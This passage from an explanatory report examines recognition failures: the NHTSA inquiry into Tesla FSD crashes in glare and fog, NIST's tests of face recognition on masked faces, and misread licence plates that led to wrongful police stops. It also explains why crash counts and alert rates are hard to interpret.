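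NHTSA also wants every document related to an internal Tesla paper called "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers the paper relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The paper is not public, but its title suggests that somebody at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, which can detect objects through fog and dust that hide them from a camera.

Tesla's 24 answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on individual crashes, software changes and driver alerts, in its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). By early December 2026, the agency had announced neither a recall nor the end of the inquiry. Tesla has settled the lawsuit over the Arizona death on undisclosed terms. According to Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*, the company said it had changed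 cameras on older vehicles and was still working with regulators.

### What nine crashes can and cannot show

The nine known crashes are good evidence that this kind of failure can happen on public roads, with serious results, but they don't show how often it happens. Dividing nine by 3.2 million vehicles would be meaningless, because that figure counts cars that have FSD, however rarely their owners use it. A meaningful crash rate would require the distance FSD has driven in glare, fog and dust. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but that would not separate fog from clear weather.

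Tesla does publish collision figures for all conditions combined. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) reports the company's figures of one major collision per 5.1 to 5.7 million miles with FSD on, and one per 2.1 million miles when people drive Teslas themselves with features such as automatic emergency braking. That is 2.4 to 2.7 times as many major collisions per mile without FSD. But drivers choose when to switch FSD on, so the comparison is partly between different roads and conditions. They can also take over when it struggles, so the FSD figure measures the car and driver together. A system could have a good overall record and still be dangerous in fog, since fog makes up a small part of most people's driving.

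The count of nine is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA is also reviewing six more incidents that may be related. Its definition of a crash requires a physical impact, so the count would exclude a case in which FSD missed a car in the fog but the driver braked in time, even though the recogniser would have failed just as badly.

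Causes are also hard to separate in crash reports. In Arizona, glare had already contributed to an accident among other drivers, a pedestrian was on the highway, and the Tesla's driver did not avoid her. A better camera, an earlier warning or a more attentive driver might each have prevented her death. It can even be uncertain whether the system was on. In October 2026 a Tesla drove into a closed section of a Californian freeway and hit a parked patrol car. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that the driver said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that it was on.

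*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identifies three fatal crashes for which federal filings list Tesla's FSD or its older Autopilot system as engaged. The public records are redacted, so they reveal little about what the cameras detected.

A large number of reports doesn't prove a defect either. Teslarati's *Tesla gets a big win regarding 2.2 million vehicle sudden acceleration recall petition* reports that on 4 December 2026 NHTSA rejected a petition to recall about 2.2 million Teslas for sudden acceleration. The agency found that the likely cause was driver error, such as pressing the wrong pedal. The visibility inquiry has stronger support because NHTSA reviewed the crashes individually and Tesla's own analysis links some of them to the degradation detector.

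### Face recognition with masks

Mask-wearing spread so quickly in 2020 that many face recognition programs were used on masked faces without having been trained on them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measured the effect in controlled tests. Unlike crash reports, these tests record the total number of attempts, so an error rate can be calculated. But they cover the software that companies submitted, not the cameras, lighting and staff at a real border gate.

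In its first report on face masks, in July 2020, NIST tested 89 algorithms developed before the pandemic. Each compared two photographs and decided whether they showed the same person. NIST used software to draw a mask onto one photograph in each pair. Among pairs that showed the same person, the most accurate algorithms failed to match about 0.3% without masks and about 5% with them. Many otherwise competent algorithms failed on 20% to 50% of the masked pairs. Errors rose as the mask covered more of the nose, and black masks caused more errors than light blue ones.

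Developers adapted to masks within months. NIST's second report, at the end of 2020, added 65 newer algorithms, and some developers had cut their error rates on masked faces by up to a factor of ten. The best algorithms now failed on 2.4% to 5% of masked pairs, about the same rate as the best algorithms in 2017 on faces without masks. The Department of Homeland Security also tested complete systems in 2020, on volunteers wearing real masks. The typical system identified about 93% of people without masks and 77% with them, while the best identified about 96% of masked people. The 2020 figures are now six years old, so they are a poor guide to how current software performs.

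The consequences depend on the type of error. If the algorithm fails to match a traveller to a passport, an officer can compare the two. Some algorithms also failed to extract usable features from a masked face, but the software detects that failure. A false match, in which the software accepts the wrong person, produces no such signal. In the first report, false matches stayed level or fell slightly when one photograph had a mask. In the second report, when both had masks, most algorithms made 10 to 100 times as many false matches as when the stored photograph was unmasked. Two people in similar masks look more alike, and the algorithm has less of each face to tell them apart.

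### Misread licence plates

Police cameras called automatic licence plate readers convert plates to text and compare them with a list of stolen or wanted vehicles. One night in March 2009, a reader in San Francisco misread Denise Green's plate, 5SOW350, as 5SOW750. The second number belonged to a stolen plate from a grey GMC truck, while Green was driving a burgundy Lexus. According to the federal appeals court's 2014 opinion in *Green v. City and County of San Francisco*, the reader's photograph was too dark and blurry for the officers in the camera car to check, but they radioed the alert anyway. The sergeant who stopped Green assumed that they had confirmed it and did not compare the whole plate. Officers held her at gunpoint and handcuffed her before somebody ran the correct number.

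The reader got one of seven characters wrong and gave no indication that the picture was unclear. A system that withheld illegible readings, as some of the document readers described earlier can, might have prevented the error. The officers could also have caught it, so the court case is evidence about police procedure as much as about image recognition. The court ruled that a jury should consider whether the stop was unlawful.

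Even when a plate reader is accurate, many of its alerts can be false, because few of the cars it scans are on the list. In an invented example, a camera scans 100,000 cars, 20 of which are stolen, and reads 98% of plates correctly. It finds about 20 stolen cars but also misreads about 2,000 plates. If 1% of those misreadings match a listed number, it raises another 20 alerts for innocent drivers, so half of all its alerts are wrong. In a field experiment in Vallejo, California, which Jason Potts described in *Police Chief* magazine in 2018, more than a third of the alerts were misreadings. The cameras would have misread a far smaller share of all the plates they scanned.

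Some wrongful stops happen even when the plate reader gets every character right. In 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, held a family with children at gunpoint because their plate number matched that of a stolen motorcycle registered in Montana. Counting this as a recognition error would overstate how often the cameras misread plates. Checking the plate's state and the type of vehicle would have prevented this stop, and checking the vehicle would also have exposed the misreading in San Francisco.
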